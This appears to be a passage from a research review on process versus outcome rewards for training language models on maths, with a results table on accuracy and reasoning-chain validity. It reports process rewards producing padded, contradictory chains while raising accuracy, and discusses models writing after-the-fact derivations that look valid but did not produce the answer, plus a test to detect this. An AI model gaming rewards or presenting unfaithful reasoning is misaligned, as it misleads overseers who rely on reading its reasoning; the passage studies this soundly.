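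Entropy weights need no extra text, and information gain needs only short passes over a known answer, so the token comparison matters little for either. But the warning about head starts applies to short training runs such as EAPO's.

Some published comparisons that count time favour dense rewards. PRIME, for example, matched the training reward of an outcome-only run in about half the time. Singh and colleagues got very poor results with a similar formula that used the model's own probabilities instead of those of a separately trained scorer. That result doesn't carry over to PRIME, because PRIME's scorer learns from the verifier's labels.

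### Are the steps still valid?

A dense reward that doesn't raise accuracy might still be worth its compute if it improved the reasoning itself. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) measured this for Qwen2.5-0.5B on grade-school maths problems. Its process reward is the share of a response's steps whose calculations match those in a reference solution, with a penalty for writing more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. The process reward needs no extra sampling. It makes the reward less all-or-nothing but doesn't locate errors, because it gives every token in a response the same credit.

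The table shows accuracy on 1,319 test questions and three measures of the reasoning chains for 45 of them. "Valid" means free of contradictions, unsupported jumps and similar faults.

| Reward | Accuracy | Valid chains | Steps matching the reference | Deviation in number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.1% | 56% | 79% | 3.0 |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 77% | 3.6 |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 64% | 6.5 |
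| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 84% | 3.5 |

The process reward alone gave the highest accuracy but the worst reasoning chains. This contradicts the paper's abstract; according to the abstract, process-only training produces more valid steps and a length closer to the reference. The model often repeated steps or digressed and then returned to the argument, and a review by GPT-4o found frequent contradictions. Giving the outcome reward a weight of 10% was associated with far more valid chains and accuracy 2.6 points lower.

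With 45 questions, 22% is 10 valid chains, 40% is 18 and 60% is 27. Sampling error could explain the gap between the process and outcome rewards, but not the gap between the process reward alone and the mixture. Oddly, the model trained to match reference steps matched fewer of them than the untrained model did. The length penalty apparently didn't prevent padding, and extra steps lower the share that match. A mixture with only 10% process reward scored 49.3%, below the outcome reward alone. Palandye and colleagues attribute this to conflicting signals, but differences between single runs could also explain it.

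Other work found better reasoning chains when a program could check the steps closely. In Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, rewards that included process checks reduced structural errors, where a step uses the wrong quantities. Sinha and colleagues rewarded a model for correctly naming a chart's type and reconstructing its data before answering, and reported that its explanations were easier to verify.

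A model could settle on an answer early and then write a valid derivation to fit it. The derivation would score highly on every measure above, even though it didn't produce the answer. This matters because people may rely on reading a model's reasoning to oversee it.

A more direct test would be to change a number in the middle of a reasoning chain, let the model continue, and check whether the final answer changes accordingly. If the answer stays the same, the model may have corrected the error, or it may not have been using that step. Distinguishing the two requires checking whether the continuation mentions the correction. This test is especially relevant to rewards that measure confidence in the answer partway through the chain, because they can reinforce settling on an answer before writing the working.
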